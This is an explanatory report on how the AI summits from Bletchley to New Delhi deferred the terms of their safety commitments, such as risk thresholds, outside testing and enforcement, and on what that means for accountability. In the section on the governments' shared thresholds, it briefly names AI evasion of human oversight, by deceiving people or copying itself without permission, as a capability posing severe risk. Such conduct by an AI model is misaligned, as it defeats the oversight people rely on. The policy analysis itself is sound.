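# How the AI summits postponed the details of their safety commitments, and whether agreements that defer their terms can hold anyone to account

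## What are the AI summits, and what does it mean for an agreement to defer its terms?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since hosted one each, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Governments and companies have made promises about AI safety at these meetings. Several of the promises depended on a detail that the participants left for later, such as how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must hold it back.

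### The summit series

| Date | Host | Official name | Main documents | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| | | | Statement on safety testing | The UK as chair, for 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science | 10 countries and the EU |
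| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| | | | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; 61 countries in a later count |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi declaration | 91 countries and international organisations |
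| | | | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | AI companies, including Indian ones |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet | None yet |

Only the Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit". Each host has chosen its own title, and none since Bletchley has included the word "safety". The subject has also widened. The British hosts focused on the most advanced models, the Koreans gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety, and in New Delhi safety was one of seven themes. For Geneva, the Swiss Federal Council chose two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

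Each summit has a different host, and no fixed rule decides who hosts next or when. The UK government (2023) confirmed the next hosts, South Korea and France, on the first day at Bletchley. After that the choice became less orderly. A month before the Paris meeting, nobody had announced its successor, as Dennis, Clifford and colleagues noted in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. They wanted a settled schedule, a clearer scope and a more transparent way of naming hosts. The next two hosts are now known. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

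Dennis and colleagues thought an interval of six to nine months might suit the speed at which AI was advancing, but the intervals have grown. Under seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, then about nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. The wait for Geneva will be sixteen months, based on the dates in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A question that governments leave for the next summit will therefore wait more than twice as long as it did after Bletchley.

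The signatories also change between summits, so the governments that meet to settle a deferred question may not be the ones that deferred it. China is listed as endorsing the Bletchley Declaration in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It appears in neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement, both of which are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but it signed again at Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but neither is among the Paris signatories in the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published or in the later count by Climate Action, in *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. All three countries endorsed the New Delhi text, according to the Embassy of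 India, Belgrade, in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 five days after the meeting.

None of these documents is a treaty, and none creates a court or sets a penalty. The companies at Seoul called their commitments voluntary. The Paris signatories used the same word when they looked back on Bletchley and Seoul, and governments in New Delhi applied it to nearly every initiative they mentioned. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) also describes the company commitments made there as voluntary.

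A company can have reason to keep a promise that no court will enforce, because it may lose the trust of its customers, staff or home government if it openly breaks it. Dennis and colleagues hoped that regular progress reports at the summits would expose companies to this pressure. The pressure only works if outsiders can tell that a company has broken its promise.

### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and thresholds

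Most of the safety promises concern *frontier AI*. The companies at Seoul defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. "General-purpose" covers the kind of model behind a chatbot, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything, but not a system that only reads X-rays. Governments at Bletchley had used a slightly broader definition that included specialised systems with harmful abilities. The Seoul definition sets no fixed level of ability, so the frontier moves whenever a developer builds a better model, and a model that others have overtaken drops out of the definition even though it is as dangerous as before.

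A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. Companies had published various kinds of safety policies before the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) names seven developers that did so in the week before the first summit. At Seoul, the companies made more specific commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the Paris meeting, explaining what level of severe risk it would consider unacceptable, which safeguards would keep its models below that level, and what it would do if a model exceeded it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below that level.

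That line is a *threshold*, a point fixed in advance beyond which a company must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, gives an example in the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). An AI system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen may pose an unacceptable risk to society. A company could adopt this as a threshold by writing it down before the model is ready. Specialists would then question the finished model about pathogens. If it gave clear instructions, the company would have to add safeguards and test again, or withhold the model. Otherwise, this risk would not prevent the release.

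The order of these steps matters because a company that waits for the test results before setting the threshold can always set it just beyond what the model can do. The Seoul companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which takes a lot of work. In the pathogen example, someone still has to decide what the specialists ask, how many attempts they get, and whether "clear" means clear to a virologist or to a first-year student.

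The pathogen example is a capability threshold, because it concerns what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which would set a limit on the estimated risk. In the Forum's view, a risk threshold would be a more direct basis for decisions, but only once there are robust ways to estimate risk. Setting one also means arguing openly about how much risk society should accept in return for the benefits.

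### Deferred specification

*Deferred specification* means agreeing to a duty now while leaving for later the terms needed to tell whether anyone has met it. This differs from setting a later deadline. When a borrower must repay £1,000 by 1 June, both sides already know what counts as repayment. If they agree instead that the borrower will repay "a fair amount", to be worked out in the spring, they have deferred the specification.

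Deferring an agreement's terms also differs from putting off a discussion. At Bletchley, participants discussed whether developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and agreed to return to this and other ambitious ideas at later summits. Nobody had accepted a duty, so there were no terms left to fill in. This matters because a government that drops a topic from an agenda has broken less of a promise than one that accepts an obligation and never settles its terms.

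The missing terms can go to three different places, and the summits supply a case of each.

Some agreements leave terms to a later meeting. The ministers at Seoul did not state any thresholds for severe risk, but said they planned to identify them with companies, researchers and civil society. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. Terms deferred in this way need a second agreement among whoever attends the later meeting, and its host may have other priorities.

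Agreements leave other terms for a separate body to settle. Ministers at Seoul also wanted guidelines for safety testing, and they looked to their AI safety institutes to help establish them. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and research their safety. The British government launched the first at Bletchley. A technical body can settle a term without the ministers meeting again, but it needs staff and authority, and a government can take away both.

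The party that made the promise decides the remaining terms. The companies at Seoul agreed to set out thresholds in their safety frameworks, with each company writing its own. When the UK government announced the commitments, it added that companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". This arrangement is the quickest because it requires nobody else's consent, but it also lets each company choose the standard it will have to meet.

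One open term can depend on another. The companies said that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements to which their home governments were party. The obvious choice would have been a shared international threshold, but the next day the governments postponed setting one.

### What accountability requires

Political scientists use "accountable" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who often mean little more than "responsible". Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Keohane had earlier stressed, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), that those who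 hold a powerful actor to account need information about it and some ability to punish it.

Both definitions assume that the forum passing judgement has standards to judge by, which the summits did not have. Grant and Keohane (2005) make this explicit in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* when they ask who should hold whom to account, and according to what standards. Olsen, in a passage quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts formulating standards, as well as applying them, as part of accountability. On his view, people who have agreed to a duty but not yet to its terms have begun to build accountability but have not finished.

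Put together, these accounts yield a test with four parts:

- a standard that people outside the actor can know;
- information about what the actor has done;
- a judge who can compare the conduct with the standard;
- consequences for the actor if it falls short.

The test helps show what the companies meant by "accountable" in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources, and openness about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where information was sensitive. Each company also promised to explain how governments, academics and the public were involved, "if at all". That wording promises some information but leaves open whether anyone other than the company will judge if it has kept its commitments.

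Deferring an agreement's terms removes the standard, one of the four parts, and this undermines the other three. Suppose a village council is worried about traffic. It installs a speed camera, a magistrate hears cases every Friday, and there is a fine for speeding. But the councillors cannot agree on a speed limit, so the sign at the edge of the village reads "Keep to the limit", with the number to follow. When a car goes by at 38 miles an hour, the camera records the speed accurately, but nobody can tell whether it is over the limit. The magistrate can call the driver in and listen to his reasons, but he has no basis for a verdict and so cannot impose a fine.

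Some conduct is clearly a violation even without the number. A driver who passes the school at 90 would break any limit the council might have chosen, and an AI company that promised to assess its models and then released one without any assessment has broken its promise wherever the thresholds are set. The difficult cases are the ones in between, where people disagree about whether the conduct was acceptable.

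What happens next in the village depends on who sets the speed limit. If the council postpones the decision to its next meeting, drivers can go at any speed until then, and for longer if the council doesn't decide at that meeting. If it leaves the decision to the county's road engineers, they may set a limit without another vote, provided they have the authority. If every driver may choose and display their own limit, enforcement by the camera and the magistrate can start the same day, but a driver who has chosen 80 is unlikely to be penalised.

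## What exactly did each summit put off?

The postponements that matter most for safety were made at Bletchley and Seoul, and Paris was the deadline for the most important of them. At Bletchley, participants mainly left topics for later. At Seoul, companies accepted duties without settling all the terms, and governments said they planned to agree on thresholds of their own. Many reports from the week of the Seoul summit treated the companies' and governments' thresholds as a single decision due in France, although different people were to set them and they would mark different levels of risk.

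### Bletchley: eight topics for later

The governments at Bletchley agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In their declaration, which the UK government published, they resolved to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, but they didn't name an action or describe when one would be appropriate. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text.

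Under their agenda, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies to deal with them, which might differ between countries. The declaration didn't specify what a policy had to contain. The governments also said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only date in the declaration is for the next meeting, which the signatories looked forward to holding in 2024.

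The next day, a smaller group went further. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed how to test new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that new models need testing for harmful capabilities both before and after release, and governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders carry out some of those tests. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and quoted Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, as saying that companies should no longer "mark their own homework".

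The participants did not agree on which tests to run, how much access a company must give the testers, or what should happen to a model that fails. Governments said they would "plan to" collaborate and would develop shared standards "in due course". A government could do very little for a year and still truthfully say that it was planning. The British hosts used firmer language in the chair's summary, published the same day, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Only the UK's new AI Safety Institute had something like a deadline. It was to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

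The same summary contains the clearest list of unfinished business. The UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" that participants would come back to:

1. putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, and setting common international safety standards that scientists can measure;
2. presuming that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe, either for current models or only above certain capability thresholds;
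3. letting governments test models early in training, and developing tools to forecast what a model will be able to do;
4. limiting how often a system may fail or surprise its users;
5. testing systems in the settings where people use them, with an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure;
6. weighing the risks of open-source models against their benefits for innovation and transparency;
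7. reducing the risk that people use models to interfere with elections;
8. spreading the benefits of AI widely and protecting people from its harms.

Support for these eight points varied widely. The participants had agreed on only one, the need for common international standards. "Multiple participants" wanted voluntary commitments to become law in due course. The summary does not identify who suggested proof of safety or how many others agreed, and on open-source models it mentions only a debate. The summary is the chair's own account of the meeting, and the other countries did not sign it.

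Nobody agreed to prepare a proposal on any of them, and South Korea and France, the next two hosts, had no obligation to put any particular item on the agenda. Only the standards come close to deferred specification, because governments had accepted that standards were needed and left their content for later.

The summaries of the first day's roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) show that some of the discussions behind the list were bolder. Scientists thought that the burden of proving safety should stay with the companies that sell AI, with researchers designing the tests. At the roundtable on loss of control, participants considered restrictions on some frontier development, and possibly a pause. A group chaired by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, discussed what developers should do, including how they should define risk thresholds. It concluded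 that company safety policies had to be in place "in months, not years", but were "just the baseline" and could not replace government standards. Responsibilities were divided the same way at Seoul six months later, where companies promised safety frameworks and governments announced work on shared thresholds.

Governments at Bletchley did not yet agree on what frontier AI could do or how dangerous it was. They postponed that question too, but put someone in charge of answering it. They backed a scientific report, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group and provided the secretariat. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, according to the British minister Saqib Bhatti in a House of Commons debate reproduced in Street Guide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the eight policies had an author, a budget or a draft due by the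 next meeting. Bengio's job was easier in one respect, because a government can welcome a report on the evidence without accepting any limit on its own companies.

### The companies' commitments at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more detailed than anything from Bletchley. The text in AGORA has eight numbered paragraphs, and in each one the companies specified part of what they would do and left another part open.

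| Commitment | What the companies fixed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| I | They will assess a model's risks before deploying it and throughout its life | Whether to assess it before and during training, which they will do "as appropriate" |
| II | They will set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model is to them, explain how they chose them and give examples | Where the thresholds lie, and who helps to define them |
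| III | They will explain how they choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | How strong the safeguards must be |
| IV | They will have a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and will continue only if the remaining risk is below it | Who checks the company's estimate of the remaining risk |
| V | They will keep investing in their ability to carry out I to IV | How much, and which outside standards to follow |
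| VI | They will assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | How much is sufficient |
| VII | They will report publicly on how they carry out I to VI | What they may withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | They will explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Whether any outsiders take part |

The most important gap is in commitment II, under which companies consult "trusted actors" about their thresholds, and home governments only "as appropriate". The drafters defined a home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, but they did not define "trusted actors". A company could therefore consult either a national testing institute or a friendly consultant. Nine of the first 16 signatories are American, according to the list in *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024),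 so more than half have the same home government to consult if they choose to.

One limit on this freedom is that it must be possible to assess a breach. This requirement appears in a footnote in the copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company that promises only to avoid "unreasonable danger" would fail the requirement, because nobody could test for such danger.

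But the footnote does not specify who must be able to make the assessment. A threshold that only the company's own staff can check, using data they never publish, arguably satisfies it. Companies may also define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the setting in which people use the model, or by a mixture of these. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at a model that helps biology graduates produce a known toxin in a supervised trial, and another sets its threshold at a model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one in a million. An outside laboratory could repeat the trial. But checking the yearly chance requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed, and two honest experts may give very different answers. The two thresholds are also hard to compare, so a customer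 or regulator could not tell which developer was being more careful. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the thresholds that companies have since written are often impossible to compare or audit.

Commitment IV contains the strongest promise in the text, to hold back a model if no safeguards can keep its risk below the thresholds. In less extreme cases, companies will continue with a model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, estimates the risk and decides whether to go ahead. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to this in remarks to *The Guardian* that Jackson quotes. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits on behalf of the people affected.

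Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, was more hopeful. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he said he expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A written threshold does give critics something to challenge, even if the company wrote it. But the forum post pointed out that checking who has complied with each paragraph would not show where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient. The post described these as the crucial questions and the hardest to write into a commitment.

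Commitment VII lets a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* drew attention to this exception when the companies signed. The exception makes sense because a full report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But each company decides for itself whether the exception applies, and a test that went badly is likely to be commercially sensitive. The companies said they should still share more details with trusted actors, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

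The companies also kept the freedom to change their approach. They wrote that their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" might evolve because the science was still developing, and that they would explain any changes in public updates. On a narrow reading, a company may revise its own framework but must always have thresholds, procedures and the other elements in the eight paragraphs. On a broader reading, the paragraphs themselves may change, and only the three general outcomes above them, such as managing risks "effectively", are fixed. Either way, a company can raise a threshold after a model has reached it, if it explains why. The text has no notice period and no rule against changing a threshold during testing. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, nevertheless counted the flexibility among the commitments' strengths, according to the UK government.

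The duty to publish a framework by the summit in France is much firmer. The companies did not write a calendar date into the text, however, and the expected date of the summit had changed. At Bletchley the hosts had expected it in November 2024, but by the Seoul summit the British government was describing it as an event for early 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) explains that the deadline became 10–11 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed up on 7 February. The commitments as published in May 2024 have no separate deadline for companies that joined later, so on a literal reading these four had three days.

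Anyone can check whether a framework exists, which makes this the easiest of the Seoul promises to monitor. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, out of 20 signatories. The commitments set no consequence for the other eight. Within days of the summit, Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had not seen "any mention of consequences".

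Governments did not offer to enforce the commitments either. In the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduces, the leaders of ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' commitments, while in the next paragraph they "welcome" their own statement on scientific cooperation. Noting something is about the weakest form of acknowledgement in diplomatic documents, and it did not oblige the leaders to check whether the companies did what they had promised.

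### The governments' plan for shared thresholds

The day after the companies signed, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit announced their own plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. Paragraph W3 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) sets out only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

Several words in that clause weaken the promise. The ministers stated an ambition, which did not oblige them to act. They aimed for proposals, which are not yet thresholds, and the proposals were for consideration, so nobody had to adopt them. If the plan had succeeded completely, governments would have arrived in Paris with some drafts to discuss.

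The ministers settled part of the subject by recognising two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help people outside any government to develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. This narrowed the task of drafting proposals considerably, but the ministers left open how much help is "meaningful". A model might save a trained chemist an afternoon in the library or guide a beginner through the whole process, and few people would judge those two kinds of help the same way.

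The ministers also didn't say who would write the proposals. They described identifying thresholds as their role in partnership with companies, academics, civil society and the international community, but put nobody in charge. Their existing AI safety institutes were suited to the job, but the ministers assigned them only the testing guidelines. A laboratory can use such guidelines to measure what a model can do, but someone still has to decide which results are too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has since published a single authoritative set of the thresholds the ministers had in mind.

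### Why the two postponements are easy to confuse

The companies' frameworks and the governments' proposals were both due by the Paris summit and concerned thresholds for severe risks, and both sets of signatories wanted outside contributions. British ministers and journalists often conflated the two.

When the summit closed, Donelan distinguished the two kinds of threshold in the UK government's press release. She said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together to set thresholds "where risks become severe". A company's threshold is higher, because it marks where a severe risk becomes intolerable. A model could therefore exceed the governments' threshold but not its developer's, in which case governments would consider it dangerous enough to need safeguards while the developer considered it acceptable without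 any.

Other parts of the same press release were worded less carefully. It first describes countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and the weaker "ambition of developing proposals" appears only later. Bhatti went further in the Commons the next day, telling MPs that countries had agreed to set the thresholds. He also correctly said that companies would publish their own thresholds before the Paris summit. About half an hour later, he told another MP that the companies' thresholds would be "divined" at the summit in France, according to the transcript in Street Guide. He probably said "defined", but that would still have been wrong, since the companies' thresholds were due before the summit.

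In that debate, Chris Bryant, speaking for the opposition, asked how governments would draw up the shared thresholds and what legal force these thresholds would have in the UK. Bhatti confirmed that the agreements were voluntary but did not explain how anyone would draw up the thresholds.

The press made similar mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described the companies' frameworks under the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", as if the summit would choose them. Jackson wrote that the ministerial statement "ties the countries to similar commitments" to those of the companies, although the ministers had not promised to publish anything or hold back any model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines" in its headline, though the article added that the statement lacked specificity. The law firm Freshfields stayed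 closer to the text and wrote that governments had "set the ambition" to develop shared thresholds.

The confusion affects whom to blame for a missed deadline. A company that had no framework by February 2025 had broken a specific promise, and the fact that governments had yet to agree on thresholds was no excuse. The governments that arrived in Paris without proposals had failed to achieve an aim. Critics could call that disappointing, but they could not point to a duty that any one government had broken.

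### The postponed items

When negotiators postpone a detail, they can agree on a *default term*, a rule that applies automatically if they fail to settle it. The ministers at Seoul, for instance, could have agreed that the strictest threshold in any company's framework would apply to every company until governments set a shared one. Neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced a default term, so the last column of the table shows the situation that continues if nobody settles the detail.

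| Item | What was settled | What was left open | Who was to fill it | By when | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing for voluntary commitments (Bletchley) | Nothing, though several participants wanted it | Which commitments, and what kind of law | Nobody named | Later summits | The commitments stay voluntary |
| Proof of safety before deployment (Bletchley) | Nothing | Which models, and what counts as proof | Nobody named | Later summits | Developers can release models without proof |
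| Common safety standards (Bletchley) | Governments need them, and they should be measurable | Their content | Governments, with no lead | "In due course" | Each country and company uses its own |
| The other six policies on the chair's list (Bletchley) | Nothing | Everything | Nobody named | Later summits | Existing practice continues |
| Testing by outsiders (Bletchley) | Models need tests before and after release, and governments have a role | Which tests, what access, and what happens after a failure | Each government; in the UK, the AI Safety Institute | In time for the next generation of models in the UK; no date elsewhere | Companies test their own models |
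| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Each company publishes one on severe risks | Much of the content | Each company | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The company has broken its promise, with no penalty |
| Company thresholds (Seoul) | Each company sets them, and it should be possible to assess a breach | Where they lie, how to measure them, and who checks | Each company, with input from "trusted actors" | The Paris summit, with freedom to revise them later | The promise to withhold a dangerous model has nothing to trigger it |
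| Shared government thresholds (Seoul) | Two kinds of capability could pose severe risks | The thresholds, and their legal force | Governments with companies, academics and civil society; no lead | An "ambition" to have proposals before Paris | Only the companies' own thresholds apply |
| Safety-testing guidelines (Seoul) | Governments plan to work on them together | Their content | AI safety institutes or similar bodies | No date | Each institute uses its own methods |

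## Why were the details put off?

The main reason the companies and ministers gave at the time was that the science of measuring AI risk was too young. That helps explain why nobody put numbers on the thresholds, but not why nobody decided who would judge a company that crossed a threshold.

The organisers of Bletchley also said that they had worked fast, and that they had kept the declaration general because China was taking part. Critics and researchers have inferred two other reasons from the outcome: that companies wanted to keep their discretion, and that the summits had no staff to carry work from one host to the next.

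No negotiating record of either summit is public. Six days after Bletchley, MPs asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, who had helped organise the summit, what had been hardest to agree on. He would not discuss the negotiations and offered only three general themes, according to the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The evidence is therefore the final texts and what participants have chosen to say about them.

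### The science was too young

At Seoul, the companies said their approaches might change because of "the evolving state of the science", according to the copy of the commitments in AGORA. Participants at Bletchley had similarly thought that decisions on AI safety needed proper evidence to earn the public's trust, and that understanding of frontier AI was still fragmented and incomplete, according to the UK government. A few days before Bletchley, Sunak had asked in a speech how a government could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), quotes the speech.

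The details were hard to set, and a minister who picked a number could easily have picked the wrong one. Clifford told MPs that neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do. After Seoul, Bhatti told the Commons that the interim scientific report had found limitations in every method of assessing risk, and that experts disagreed even about what current systems could do, according to the transcript in Street Guide.

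But everyone at Seoul expected companies to set thresholds within nine months, using the same science. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had safety frameworks, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew inspiration from them. It made some sense to let the companies go first, because a company can correct a bad threshold by publishing an update, whereas 27 countries and the EU would have to negotiate again. That reason rests on how hard it is for governments to agree, though, rather than on the state of the science.

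The EU had already chosen a number when the ministers met at Seoul. Its AI Act, passed two months earlier, set special rules for general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks, and initially identified them by whether their training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Act showed that a legislature could adopt a rough threshold while scientists were still arguing. It did not solve the problem that the ministers were putting off, because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

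Immature science explains at most part of the delay, because the signatories also left open terms that need no new science. They did not settle who judges whether a company has crossed its threshold, who receives reports and how often, or what happens to a company that breaks its promise. As a result, each company judges itself, reports without a timetable and faces no set consequence.

It was possible to write these terms at the time. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, President Biden had issued an executive order that required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. Most of the Seoul signatories were American. The order had already settled who would report to whom about their most advanced future models, and the companies could have copied that into their commitments.

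Access for outside testers is a similar case. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was agreement on the broad principle that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Testers would use the chatbot if that is how people will use the model, and would get the whole model if the company will publish it for anyone to alter. That rule fits into a sentence or two, but the statement on safety testing did not specify how much access testers would get.

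The scientific explanation gives a fair reason for delaying the first judgement. A judge needs reliable tests, and the oldest AI safety institute was only six months old when the companies signed. But the signatories could still have named the judge and set a later starting date.

The companies did settle some procedures that each could carry out by itself, such as publishing a framework by a deadline and assigning responsibilities to staff. They left open the procedures that would have given somebody else a say, and the state of the science does not explain that pattern.

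### The governments had too little in common

Clifford told MPs that the organisers "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", but that in return they had brought China to the table, which he called a huge step forward. Even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the talks began. Some Conservative politicians had opposed inviting China at all, but according to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team believed that any agreement without Chinese support would mean far less.

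If China's presence had been the main obstacle, the texts that China did not sign should be much more precise. The second day at Bletchley provides a good test of this, because the organisers split the participants. Ministers from all the countries, including China, discussed the scientific report, while Sunak chaired a separate session on safety testing for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries. Clifford denied that a quarrel had caused the split. He said that testing was intrusive and so suited countries that already cooperated on security, and that the Chinese and Western companies served separate markets in any case.

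The like-minded group went further than the declaration, but it still left open which tests to run and what a failure would mean. The same thing happened at Seoul. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China took part in the ministers' meetings there but did not join their agreement. The 27 countries that did sign stated only an ambition to develop proposals.

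Those 27 also differed among themselves on regulation. The EU was bringing in binding rules, while the British government had written in March 2023 that specific regulation of the models behind chatbots would be "premature". The hosts at Seoul may also have written an undemanding text in the hope that China would sign, and learned too late that it would not. Early drafts would show whether this happened, but none is public.

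Disagreement between governments explains some of the postponed items better than others. Clifford's three themes were whether developers should release powerful models openly, how many kinds of harm count as a safety problem, and what the countries that use AI should expect from the few that make it. Open-source models and the sharing of benefits appear on the chair's list of postponed policies. Clifford's themes did not include reporting, judging or penalties, perhaps because he was being discreet or because nobody had pressed for them. Disagreements between governments also cannot directly explain the gaps in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which only companies signed.

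### There was little time

Sunak announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it at the start of November. Clifford said he had arrived in the department ten weeks before the hearing, or about nine weeks before the summit. The organisers deliberately kept the interval before the next summit short. Clifford called it "a bit of a coup" to have agreed on six months instead of twelve, since a slower process would have produced a scientific report that was already out of date when it appeared.

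Detailed terms do take time. Three leading developers agreed in the summer of 2023 to let the British government test their models, but in November the two sides were still negotiating the contracts, which Clifford described as "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security issues involved. If one government needed months to settle terms with three companies that wanted to cooperate, 27 governments could hardly have settled common thresholds between November and May. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that the Seoul meetings generally took place online, which cannot have helped much either.

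Yet people finished other difficult work in the same six months. Bengio's group wrote its interim report with an advisory panel from 30 countries, while the UN's climate panel, as Bhatti told the Commons, takes five to seven years over each of its reports. Sixteen companies on three continents also signed eight paragraphs of newly drafted commitments. Lack of time can explain why the ministers at Seoul set no thresholds, but not why they didn't say who would draft the proposals, which would have taken little time.

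### Companies wanted to keep their discretion

An AI company loses money when it holds back a finished model. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and Clifford thought it could do so only because it had no serious rival then. By late 2023 it had several, and he expected heavy commercial pressure to release the next version early. A company under such pressure has good reason to promise careful testing, which reassures customers, and to avoid promising that an outsider can stop a release.

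The Seoul text is what we would expect if the companies reasoned this way. Wherever an outsider might have gained power over a release, the wording leaves the choice to the company, often with the phrase "as appropriate". Critics noticed this at once. In the Commons debate, Bryant asked whether companies developing the most advanced AI were still "marking their own homework", which Sunak had criticised at Bletchley. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed the idea of thresholds but told Computer Weekly that it was vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" for AI development, which a company cannot supply alone.

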